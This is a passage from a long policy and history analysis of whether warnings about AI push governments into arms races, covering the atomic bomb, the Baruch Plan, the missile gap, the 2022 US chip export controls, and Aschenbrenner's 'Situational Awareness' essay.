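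He calls the national-security case for slowing down fragile, although he helped to write one version of it. It depends on the belief that AI could give a decisive advantage, which many people who worry about AI don't share, and on unsettled technical details. A government might decide that its spies could not find a hidden Chinese project, so that neither a treaty nor a threat of sabotage would protect it. It might decide that China would never risk a war over AI, or that its own data centres were safe under a mountain or under the sea. Any one of these conclusions could turn the argument into one for racing. Officials would still believe in the decisive advantage, having come to believe in it through the case for restraint, but they would have lost their reason not to pursue it.

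## The German bomb, the Baruch Plan and the missile gap

Landau-Taylor bases his forecast on the claim that, over the last century, the US government has turned to military research "every time" somebody persuaded it that a new technology was powerful and important. He names no examples, but the atomic bomb is the obvious one, and historians know a good deal about how the scientists' warnings reached the president.

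### Einstein's letter

Just before Christmas 1938, two chemists in Berlin discovered that the uranium atom could split. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret, now feared that Hitler would get a bomb first. He and two fellow refugees persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt.

The *Einstein-Szilard Letter* (Einstein, 1939) is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction was almost certain to come soon, but that powerful bombs were only "conceivable". A bomb carried by boat might destroy a port, though it would perhaps be too heavy for an aircraft. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium, and find money for university laboratories, partly from private donors. He mentioned Germany only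 at the end, where he noted that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized.

Roosevelt heard about the letter in October 1939, more than two months after Einstein signed it. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010), relates that Roosevelt was noncommittal at first but changed his mind over breakfast the next day, because he thought the United States could not risk Hitler alone having such bombs. He set up a committee, and the government first spent money on the work, $6,000, in February 1940. Private foundations paid for most of the research in 1939 and 1940. In May and July 1941, scientists reviewing the programme for the National Academy of Sciences still could not promise a bomb before 1945.

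That July, a British committee codenamed MAUD calculated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that sustains a chain reaction, would make an enormous explosion. The committee thought an existing aircraft could carry such a bomb, and that one could be ready in about two years. James Conant, one of the US government's chief science administrators, had wanted to shelve work on uranium until the war was over. But the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014) quotes him as saying that September, "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

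On 9 October 1941 Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to move as fast as possible on research, but to check with him before producing anything. He sent his written approval in January 1942, after Pearl Harbor, and in March he wanted the whole project to move faster. Gosling dates the start of the race to that spring.

The letter does well on some of the five tests and poorly on others. Einstein had access to Roosevelt, who acted from the motive the physicists had given him. But 26 months passed between the letter and the October decision, and the British findings explain the timing much better. Fear of Germany also motivated the British work, as Physics Today's *The Early Days of Pugwash* recounts, and that work drew on calculations by two more refugees, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls. Scientists' warnings therefore mattered in both countries, but in Washington the warning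 led only to a committee and a small amount of graphite until there was evidence that a bomb was practical.

AI policy may have followed a similar path. If officials heard warnings about superintelligence for years but took them seriously only after ChatGPT, then the new technology gave them a reason to listen, and they drew on the warnings to understand what it might mean. It would be very hard to say how much the warnings and the technology each contributed.

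### The race after the rival dropped out

Germany gave up on an atomic bomb at about the time America started in earnest. Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?* (2022), an essay on mistaken races by Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk. Hitler's advisers expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers for other weapons. Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist on the German project, also could not guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere.

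The Allies didn't know this. They sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind their advancing armies to find out. In November 1944, eight months before the first American test, the mission captured papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no atomic bomb and would not have one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

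Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left that Christmas Eve, and the security officers told him not to discuss his reasons. In his *Rotblat Account*, written some forty years later, he tries to explain why others stayed. The reason he heard most often was that they wanted to see whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

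The project had acquired other purposes by the time its original reason disappeared. In March 1944 Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remark over dinner that its real aim was to subdue the Soviets. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a first-strike weapon.

The same scientists had much less success when they warned about the bomb itself. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Roosevelt in 1944 to urge talks with the Soviet Union before an arms race began. Bohr thought he had made an impression, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the meeting mainly left the impression that he might be a security risk. In July 1945 Szilard, whose earlier warning about a rival had helped to start a bomb programme, joined some 70 colleagues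 in petitioning President Truman to limit the bomb's use. They warned that American cities would be in constant danger if rival powers had such weapons. Belfield writes that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept the petition from reaching Truman.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the American government offered to give up its atomic monopoly, which Landau-Taylor's rule would not predict. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson adopted a scheme largely inspired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed Los Alamos. A United Nations authority would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a weapon. The United States would hand over its bombs and factories in stages.

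Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch opened in June by telling the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). He had made the plan tougher by adding swift punishment for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto, and by starting the process with a survey of Soviet resources. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would ban atomic weapons, destroy them within three months, and only then discuss how to verify compliance.

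Neither side changed its position. At the end of December the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the approval had no practical effect because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to sink the Baruch Plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945 and seems to have feared neither the bomb nor an arms race. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* introduces documents from his archive that show he followed the talks closely, but he may only have wanted to deny Washington a propaganda victory. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

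Inspection was a problem even for people who wanted an agreement. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets had only two things to bargain with, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that America wanted them to reveal both before it decided whether to go ahead. But Washington could hardly destroy its bombs on Stalin's word, and any inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have shown them what to attack.

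Only some of the officials who failed to reach a deal, then, had accepted the danger. Acheson's advisers had, but many of the people who had to approve a deal thought of the bomb as "the winning weapon", a cheap substitute for the troops America was bringing home, and they weren't very worried about a race because they expected to stay ahead. Groves thought the Soviets lacked the industry and the high-grade uranium. A joke went round Washington that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. The Soviets tested their first bomb in August 1949. In terms of the previous section's worked example, these officials believed in the large prize and discounted the danger, so they had little reason to take risks for mutual restraint.

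### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That November a panel advising President Eisenhower warned in the Gaither Report that the Soviets were pulling ahead in missiles. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then starting work at RAND, a think tank close to the Air Force. In a memoir that Belfield quotes, he recalled that the Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet missiles by 1960 or 1961, perhaps by 1959, and thousands later in the decade. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground.

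According to Ellsberg, a new intelligence estimate in 1961 found exactly four Soviet intercontinental missiles, all at one site, when the United States had about forty. He was shaken by the number and by what it implied about Soviet intentions. The Soviets could have built many more missiles in the previous three years but had chosen not to, so they probably weren't planning the surprise attack that he and his colleagues had been working day and night to prevent.

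Several parties had gained from the error. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, and Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) says this helped him win. Nobody is sure how far he believed in it. The Air Force gained an argument for more missiles, while officials sidelined doubters in the Army and Navy. Nikita Khrushchev also gained, at least for a while, because the American estimates lent credibility to his false boast that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

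The correction did little good, and the American missile build-up carried on. The government classified the new estimate above Top Secret, so most people who believed in the gap never saw it. In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech signalling to the Soviets that Washington knew the missile gap did not exist. Khrushchev had withdrawn an ultimatum over Berlin four days earlier and seems to have taken the speech as a deliberate humiliation. Nine days after the speech, the Soviets exploded the largest bomb anyone has ever tested.

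The missile gap is poor evidence for Landau-Taylor's claim, because nobody in 1957 needed persuading that missiles were important. The mistake was to overestimate the Soviet missile programme. That is much closer to Ó hÉigeartaigh's accusation that interested parties invented a Chinese race to superintelligence, although the Soviet programme did exist.

### What Belfield took from it

Belfield published his essay, addressed to the people most worried about AI, some months before ChatGPT came out. He feared that they would believe in an "AGI gap" and call for a crash programme to close it. A programme that took the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project at its peak, 0.4 per cent, would cost about $84 billion a year. He thought the most likely version was an American project driven by fear of a Chinese one, which is roughly what a congressional commission recommended in 2024.

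Belfield advises researchers to check that a rival really is racing before they support a sprint, by tracking its computing power and its government's spending and watching whether its best scientists stop publishing. He also wants them to be wary of secrecy, which let both errors persist, and to remember that neither project could have succeeded without experts willing to work on it. The essay also describes how Ellsberg and a young colleague turned down RAND's generous pension because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect it. Belfield had heard people in AI safety say the same about their own pensions.

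Two commenters raised good objections. One thought Belfield was judging with hindsight, since nobody in 1939 could rule out a Nazi bomb, and even a small chance of one justified a great deal. Belfield largely agreed, but said he was struck by how little changed once the truth was known. The other pointed out that he had chosen two cases in which the rival was not racing. Governments also make the opposite mistake, as American officials did when they expected the Soviet bomb years later than it came. Belfield replied that he had meant to write a cautionary tale and could not say which error was more common. His essay gives good reason to check whether a rival is really racing, but little evidence of how likely that is.

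### When Washington accepted limits

Two agreements from 1972 suggest that "every" is too strong. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stocks. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to officials that germ weapons would mostly help poorer countries threaten America. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, opened for signature in 1972.

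The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then, Belfield writes, ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly because its leaders assumed the Americans were cheating. Scientists' warnings had led the United States to end its programme, so the Soviet Union was racing against one that no longer existed. The convention had no system of inspections that could have shown Soviet leaders this.

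The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is closer to the argument about decisive advantage. A country that could shoot down every incoming missile could attack without fear of retaliation, so each side had reason to answer the other's defences with more missiles. In the 1972 treaty, Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit their defences to two sites each, too few to protect a whole country. Each side could check this by satellite, without visiting the other's bases. Belfield traces some of the thinking behind the treaty to a seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960, many of whose members later joined the government. Here experts persuaded officials that pursuing a decisive technology was dangerous for both sides, and the officials limited it. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

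Landau-Taylor has a fair answer to both cases. The United States had developed germ weapons and missile defences for military use before it limited either, and it gave up little that its generals badly wanted. Both cases fit his rule if it says only that military research comes first. But the warnings did affect what happened after that research. These cases are hard to apply to AI because, if the first superintelligence gave its owner permanent control, nobody could negotiate limits afterwards.

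### Where the comparison fails

Einstein wrote to Roosevelt a month before Germany invaded Poland, and Roosevelt approved large-scale work when the United States was already at war. Belfield himself doubts that America would have spent so much on a bomb in peacetime. The United States and China are not at war, so a warning about AI has to be more persuasive than Einstein's, or officials will respond with something cheaper than a Manhattan Project.

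Zaidi and Dafoe list other differences. Hiroshima showed everyone what an atomic bomb did, whereas the danger of losing control of AI is still largely a matter of argument. Additional nuclear weapons also add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack. With AI, there is no obvious point at which a government could decide it had enough, which makes a settlement like that of 1972 harder to imagine.

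The biggest difference between the bomb and AI is who builds them. In 1941 no company was going to separate uranium-235 on its own, so the bomb depended on a decision by the president. Private firms now lead in AI and sell what they make, and they would keep building it even if Washington did nothing. A government that wanted to win the race could leave them unregulated, buy their products, or keep the best chips from its rival, without starting a military project.

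## The American chip export controls of 2022

The Biden administration tried to keep the best chips from China in October 2022, less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Critics such as Triolo see this as the point where the risk thinkers' ideas became American policy. It is also the easiest decision to check, because dozens of officials have since described how it came about. Several of the people who designed the controls came from a think tank whose founding was funded by a donor worried about AI catastrophe.

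### What the rules restricted

Developers train the most capable AI systems on thousands of specialised chips working together. In 2022 the leading chips were the A100 and the new H100, both designed by the American company Nvidia. On 7 October the Commerce Department, which licenses sensitive exports, required a licence to sell such chips, or computers containing them, to China. It set out the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).

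The department also wanted to stop China making its own advanced chips. Suppliers now needed a licence to equip any factory in China that made processors at 14 or 16 nanometres or below, a standard the industry's leaders had reached around 2014, or comparable memory chips. If the factory's owner was Chinese, officials would refuse the licence by default. Americans who helped such a factory also needed a licence, as did anyone exporting parts that China could use to build its own chip-making machines.

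Much of this trade never passes through the United States, because Taiwanese factories make most of the best chips. The department therefore relied on the *foreign direct product rule*, under which the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of the controls, gave military and humanitarian reasons for them. It said China used the chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons and watch its own citizens. In its announcement, the bureau noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but did not mention AGI or an irreversible lead.

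### From a sufficient lead to the largest possible one

Three weeks earlier, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had explained the change of aim behind the rules in a speech at a Washington think tank, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in certain key technologies, but that with advanced logic and memory chips, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

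AI gives a specific reason for abandoning the old standard. Suppose each generation of chips does twice the work of the last for the same electricity. A missile designer two generations behind gets only a quarter of the computing power, because a missile has room for only so many chips. But an AI developer two generations behind can buy four times as many chips, pay for four times the electricity, and train the same system. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose history of Biden's China policy draws on interviews with 33 former officials, reports that officials reasoned this way. They expected China to match advanced chips by combining many older ones, and they did not expect cost or energy to stop it.

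The White House technology team also assumed that AI capability would rise exponentially with computing power, so a small restriction early on would have large effects later. This assumption was the closest the policy came to Bostrom's argument, in which a small lead grows until nobody can close it. But the evidence the team had in 2021 didn't show that a lead would grow this way. The previous year Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and his colleagues had published a paper on *scaling laws*, which showed that a language model's errors fall at a predictable rate as developers train it with more compute. If a developer has a tenth of its rival's compute, its model makes more errors by a fixed proportion, and that proportion doesn't grow as both of them spend more. The lead would widen by itself only if there were some other effect, such as AI speeding up AI research.

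In public, Sullivan gave broader reasons. He listed three families of important technologies: biotechnology, clean energy, and a group that included AI, microelectronics and quantum computing. He was also impressed by the effect of sanctions on Russia, which was putting chips from dishwashers into military equipment. He concluded that export controls could impose costs on a rival and, over time, wear down its forces, as well as prevent it from acquiring technology.

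### The think tank and its funder

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown University in January 2019 with a five-year, $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Two more grants in 2021 brought the total to nearly $102 million. Open Philanthropy made the first grant under its programme on risks from advanced AI, and the reasons it gave in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* count against the view that it was trying to start a race. It complained that national security officials were often too focused on technological superiority, which does nothing to prevent accidents. It feared that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could make accidents and arms races much more likely, and it hoped that better-advised officials would take those dangers seriously.

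Less than four years later, several people who had worked at CSET helped write a policy of having the largest possible lead. The grant may not have had its intended effect, its recipients may have come to think that a large lead was safer, or they may never have shared the funder's priorities. CSET's founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese technology and a former military appeals judge, and a grant doesn't make people with those backgrounds focus on AI risk.

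Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, did come from that world. He had worked at Bostrom's institute, though he had also run the American intelligence agencies' research organisation. Open Philanthropy thought so highly of him that it said it would reconsider its support if he left. Ben Buchanan came from cybersecurity scholarship instead. He became interested in AI around 2015 because he thought it would have a broader impact than hacking, and in July 2019 he testified to a Senate committee about export controls (Buchanan 2019).

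The CSET papers of 2020 make the case for controls in fairly conventional terms. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) warned of substantial security risks if democracies lost their lead in AI. In *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, Buchanan (2020) described modern AI as a product of computing power, algorithms and data. That summer he argued in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington worried too much about data and too little about computing power.

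The most detailed proposal was *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020). Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan sold more than 90 per cent of the world's chip-making equipment, and China made about 2 per cent. Khan and Flynn estimated that if the three countries refused to supply China, its share of world chip-making capacity, adjusted for quality, would fall from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent. China would then have to import its best chips. Khan and Flynn wanted democracies to keep selling China those chips for peaceful commercial use, but refuse to sell them to its armed forces and surveillance agencies.

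Their reasons were hypersonic missiles, nuclear weapons design, surveillance and human rights, and they treated AI as one important use of chips among several. They also asked for narrower controls than Washington eventually imposed. If China can't make advanced chips but can still buy them, Chinese buyers risk losing their supply if they misbehave. The 2022 rules gave up much of that leverage by cutting off sales of the chips as well.

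Another paper, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, comes closer to the risk thinkers' concerns. It recommends the same dependence partly so that the United States and its allies can ensure that AI and other technologies are developed "safely and ethically". This assumes that the countries that control the chips will use that control for safety.

The other main source of ideas was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 and on which Matheny sat. Its 2021 report recommended export controls on China. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research, told reporters for The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that the idea formed when the staff saw that America controlled a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had already shown there was a legal way to use it.

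By 2021 the people who had made these proposals were in a position to carry them out. Matheny oversaw technology policy across the White House. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, became the National Security Council's senior director for technology, and several former officials consider him a key architect of the controls. Saif Khan, McGuire and Buchanan joined them.

The evidence that the CSET researchers had access to policymakers is at least as good as the evidence of access for any other explanation of the controls, but policymakers may have sought them out. According to The Wire China, the incoming team received instructions during Biden's transition to start work on controls for chip-making equipment. So someone senior already wanted such controls, and may have hired the researchers because they knew how to design them. The restrictions on AI chips themselves extended that plan,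 and the researchers' ideas about AI seem to have mattered most there.

### What the officials had in mind

Accounts of the officials' motives differ. Most date from 2025 or later, when it made officials look good to have foreseen the importance of AI chips in 2021. In August 2025, WIRED, drawing on more than ten former officials and experts, reported that some of those involved had AGI in mind. Others cited cyberattacks, hypersonic missiles or surveillance.

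Buchanan may have belonged to both groups. In *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, he says that the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in May 2020, convinced him and others heading for the administration that computing power would determine progress in AI. He admits that they could not prove it at the time. But he also says the controls "don't need AGI assumptions to be smart policies". Officials justifying the controls talked about nuclear weapons and code-breaking before they considered very powerful AI.

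This is quite believable, but it describes how officials defended the policy, and people can defend a policy with a reason their colleagues will accept more easily than their own. A nuclear weapons argument would certainly have been easier to get through a committee in 2021 than a forecast about AGI. But if the rest of the government agreed because of that argument, the argument also helped cause the decision.

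The Carnegie Endowment history goes further than Buchanan. It reports that Biden officials considered restrictions on technology essential for winning the race to AGI, with its power to reshape economics, politics and war. The notes to the surrounding passages cite interviews, but the note to this sentence gives the title of the White House summary of Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in November 2022 and links to a McKinsey explainer on AGI. The note may be a mistake, and an interview in which an official said this would be excellent evidence, but as it stands the sentence is weak evidence.

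Interviews do support a related claim, that officials believed AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology were close to breakthroughs that would disproportionately benefit whichever country made them first, and that losing would be disastrous. This belief goes beyond a general wish for competitiveness but falls short of a belief in decisive strategic advantage, because nobody thinks a good quantum computer would let the first country to build one dominate the world.

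Other evidence suggests that senior officials did not expect such a decisive outcome. The Carnegie Endowment describes officials who accepted that China and its ruling party were permanent, that neither country could defeat the other without catastrophic damage, and that the aim was coexistence on terms favorable to America. Sullivan later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that careful diplomacy could keep the rivalry from turning into war even after very powerful AI arrived. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra speaks of keeping America's advantage in chip-making for as long as China can't make the technology itself. He treats that advantage as temporary, though a temporary lead could still be decisive if it came at the right time.

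The officials who designed the controls clearly believed that AI would be very powerful and that compute was the way to influence it. Triolo's account is about half right. Compute governance does seem to have shaped the policy, but little that officials wrote or said in 2022 suggests they believed, as he claims, that the winner would gain a decisive and permanent advantage.

### What would have happened anyway

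By 2022, American officials had been restricting Chinese technology companies for years. In 2019 the first Trump administration barred the telecoms company Huawei from buying American technology without a licence. Suppliers got round this by arguing that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration closed that loophole with the foreign direct product rule, which stopped the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from supplying Huawei. The administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the same blacklist as Huawei and pressed the Dutch government to stop the equipment maker ASML from selling its most advanced machines to China.

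These officials were worried about Huawei's networks, China's armed forces and a Chinese plan to spend about $150 billion on its chip industry over ten years, and none of these worries depended on a theory of superintelligence. In ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan said he regarded competition with China as a defining feature of geopolitics from the beginning. The Pentagon separately worried that the Chinese military was catching up. The government also used the foreign direct product rule, the most aggressive part of the 2022 policy, against Russia. At a Christmas party in 2021, as Russian troops massed near Ukraine, Sullivan asked why the government wouldn't do to Russia what it was planning to do to China, and it did so two months later.

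Lobbying by companies can't explain the controls, because the companies with the most to lose fought them. One White House official described Nvidia's campaign as "scorched-earth". Public excitement about AI can't explain them either, since ChatGPT did not exist yet. By the summer of 2021 the most senior national security officials had approved the technology team's strategy paper, and by the end of the year the team had a plan for the first controls. Biden approved it in early 2022. Officials then spent months negotiating with allies and arguing among themselves, until Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August and China responded with missiles and warships. Officials told The Wire China and the Carnegie Endowment that this made it easier to act. Nvidia was also about to begin full production of the H100, and officials wanted the rules in place before Chinese companies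 could buy it.

Treasury officials were the main opponents of the controls inside the government. They expected China to catch up whatever Washington did, and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology, partly because that would give the United States more leverage in future negotiations about AI. Their position on chip sales was close to what Khan and Flynn had recommended in 2020. Biden sided with the hawks. His former officials recall that he simply didn't want America to hand China technology that could endanger American lives.

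The Biden administration would probably have restricted chip-making equipment without CSET's help, because it had given instructions to do so before the researchers took up their posts and had Trump's precedents to follow. The case that CSET had influence is stronger for the restrictions on AI chips. Previous controls had mostly targeted particular companies or military users, while these covered a whole country and depended on a chip's performance. Doug O'Laughlin of the consultancy SemiAnalysis said that the complete ban on selling AI chips to China was one of the biggest surprises.

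The controls came before ChatGPT. After its release, with Republicans in Congress demanding tougher controls, some restriction on AI chips would probably have followed within a year or two, whoever worked in the White House. Buchanan is proud that the government acted before the rest of the world had noticed. The people from CSET and the commission probably made the controls broader and brought them forward, perhaps by a year or more. They did so because of a theory about compute that was popular among thinkers about AI risk, but anyone who had read the scaling-laws paper could have reached the same theory without fearing or wanting world domination.

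This warning travelled much faster than the physicists' letter to Roosevelt. The CSET researchers held the relevant jobs, so they didn't have to persuade a president from outside. They also had evidence from GPT-3, which most people in Washington had not looked at.

### How the controls grew

A government that wants the largest possible lead, rather than one it could judge sufficient, always has a reason to add another rule. Biden had asked his team for narrowly targeted controls, and Sullivan spoke of a "small yard" of technologies behind a "high fence", but the range of restricted technologies grew every year.

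Some of the expansion of the controls was meant to close gaps in the 2022 rules. Nvidia responded to those rules by designing two slightly weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800, which fell just outside the limits. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone containing a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, much more advanced than the rules were supposed to let Chinese factories produce. SMIC had no access to the newest lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, so it used older ones and printed each complex pattern in several simpler steps. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the phone as the most dramatic sign that American officials had underestimated China's ability to work around technical limits.

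In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned the A800 and H800. Its new rules considered a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker had designed or marketed it for data centres. They also covered the overseas branches of Chinese companies. Commerce officials had proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip roughly equivalent to the A800, but the White House and the other three agencies refused. In December 2024 the department restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. It also extended American authority over chip-making equipment made abroad, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands, which had already agreed to their own controls.

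The largest extension of the controls came in Biden's last days in office, when his administration issued the *AI diffusion rule*. The rule governed AI chip sales to the whole world because officials feared that China would buy chips through third countries such as the United Arab Emirates. A former official compared the general approach to a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025 and later allowed some chip sales to China that Biden's officials would have refused.

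The controls as they stood by 2024 are weaker evidence of where the policy came from. AI had become front-page news, members of Congress were accusing the Commerce Department of putting companies' profits before security, and the government was defending a policy it already had. Any of these would have been enough to produce stricter rules. Not everyone who enforced the controls believed in them. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who had pressed allies hard to join in, said in December 2024 that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand".

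### Is denying chips a way of racing?

Landau-Taylor predicted that a government convinced of AI's importance would drive military research. With the 2022 controls, Washington instead slowed China's progress, without building an AI system of its own or ordering American laboratories to speed up. The administration paired the controls with $52 billion for American chip manufacturing and research, which Sullivan boasted was more than the Manhattan Project had cost in real terms. Buchanan says the money was meant to bring chip-making back to the United States and had nothing to do with AGI.

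Supporters of the controls can reply, as Aschenbrenner does, that a large lead leaves time for safety. Buchanan similarly says the best defence of the policy is that it gains time, and that a country that wastes this time gets "zero points". He is concerned more with how well the Pentagon and the spy agencies use AI than with systems escaping control.

The racing model of Armstrong and colleagues shows when this defence works. When all the teams know one another's skill, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions, the follower would benefit from cutting its own and overtaking. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader takes 0.6 of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If export controls widen the lead to 0.4 and the enmity stays the same, the chance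 of disaster falls to 20 per cent. But if they also raise the enmity to 0.8, it rises to 50 per cent, even though the leader is further ahead. Controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase the enmity.

Nobody can measure either quantity well. Beijing certainly took the controls as a hostile act, and it responded by restricting mineral exports and pushing harder to make its own chips. The model also treats America as a single team, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete with one another. A laboratory that slowed down for safety would lose ground to an American competitor, however few chips reached China. The American government would also have to restrain its own companies to turn a national lead into time for safety, and the 2022 rules did not require them to slow down.

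Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in return for help with civilian nuclear power and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate about disarmament. The chip controls offered China nothing comparable, so the analogy with nuclear nonproliferation fails on this point. The controls could still be useful in a future agreement, because a government that can withhold chips can offer to supply them in exchange for inspections. The Treasury worried that this offer would lose its value as China learned to do without American chips.

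If AGI arrives while China still depends on foreign chips, the controls will have given America its largest lead when a lead is most valuable. If it arrives later, China may have its own supply and no reason to bargain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent* (2026) similarly argues that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being close. Its evidence was that AI progress had reached a plateau, which events have since refuted, but its point about timing still stands. Buchanan would reject that point, because he thinks the use of chips for nuclear weapons and code-breaking is enough to justify the controls.

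Risk thinkers who support strict controls and those who oppose them can both quote Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding CSET. Open Philanthropy wanted officials who understood AI well enough to take its dangers seriously, and some of the people it funded understood how much computing power would matter earlier than almost anyone else in Washington. But it had also warned against pursuing superiority single-mindedly, and the policy those people helped design had no level of superiority at which it would stop.

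## Situational Awareness and the call for an AGI Manhattan Project, 2024

The officials who designed the 2022 chip controls mostly defended them without mentioning AGI. By the end of 2024, a commission that advises Congress was asking for a crash programme to build it. Many people credit or blame *Situational Awareness*, an essay Leopold Aschenbrenner published that June, for the change.

Aschenbrenner had worked among the risk thinkers, first at the FTX Future Fund, which funded projects on catastrophic risks, and then on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was trying to work out how to control AI smarter than its makers. He has said that OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by about 2027, with superintelligence soon after, and warned that the US government was ready for neither.

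### Why the lead would be decisive

In the opening of the chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner says he thinks no country could make up for falling behind in superintelligence, because it would speed up work on every kind of weapon at once. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than ten years. By contrast, a country that falls behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles can make up for it elsewhere.

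Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a lead in superintelligence would mean militarily. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had little or no advantage in numbers. The ground war lasted a hundred hours. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence fits a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's.

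The Gulf War coalition had also spent decades building its weapons, and a better tank design doesn't win battles until the tanks are built. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build the weapons too, and that robot factories would build more robot factories, until the leading side could produce billions of drones. He argues that nuclear weapons would not save the losing side, since mouse-sized drones could sabotage its missiles and cheap interceptors could stop any it launched. He thinks a lead of a few months might be decisive if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

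Aschenbrenner describes what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, but adds a date and names a rival. He also argues that losing would be permanent, because a dictator with a robot army and perfectly obedient robot police would no longer have to worry about soldiers turning on him. A reader who believes this has an enmity close to 1 in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, because they would see hardly any outcome as worse than China winning.

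He argued that China could win. Its factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and he estimated that Huawei's AI chip was only two or three times worse than Nvidia's on performance per dollar. Over the previous decade China had built about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and he expected power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. America's main advantage was in algorithms, and he thought security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal them.

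Aschenbrenner did not say that China was racing. He wrote about what would happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". He expected the same events, such as AI doing the work of software engineers and companies building trillion-dollar data centres, to alert both governments. If he is right, progress in AI would eventually have started the race without anybody's essay. But he also advised Washington to assume a full Chinese effort, and a government that took this advice would start racing before it had evidence of that effort.

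### The danger as a reason to get ahead

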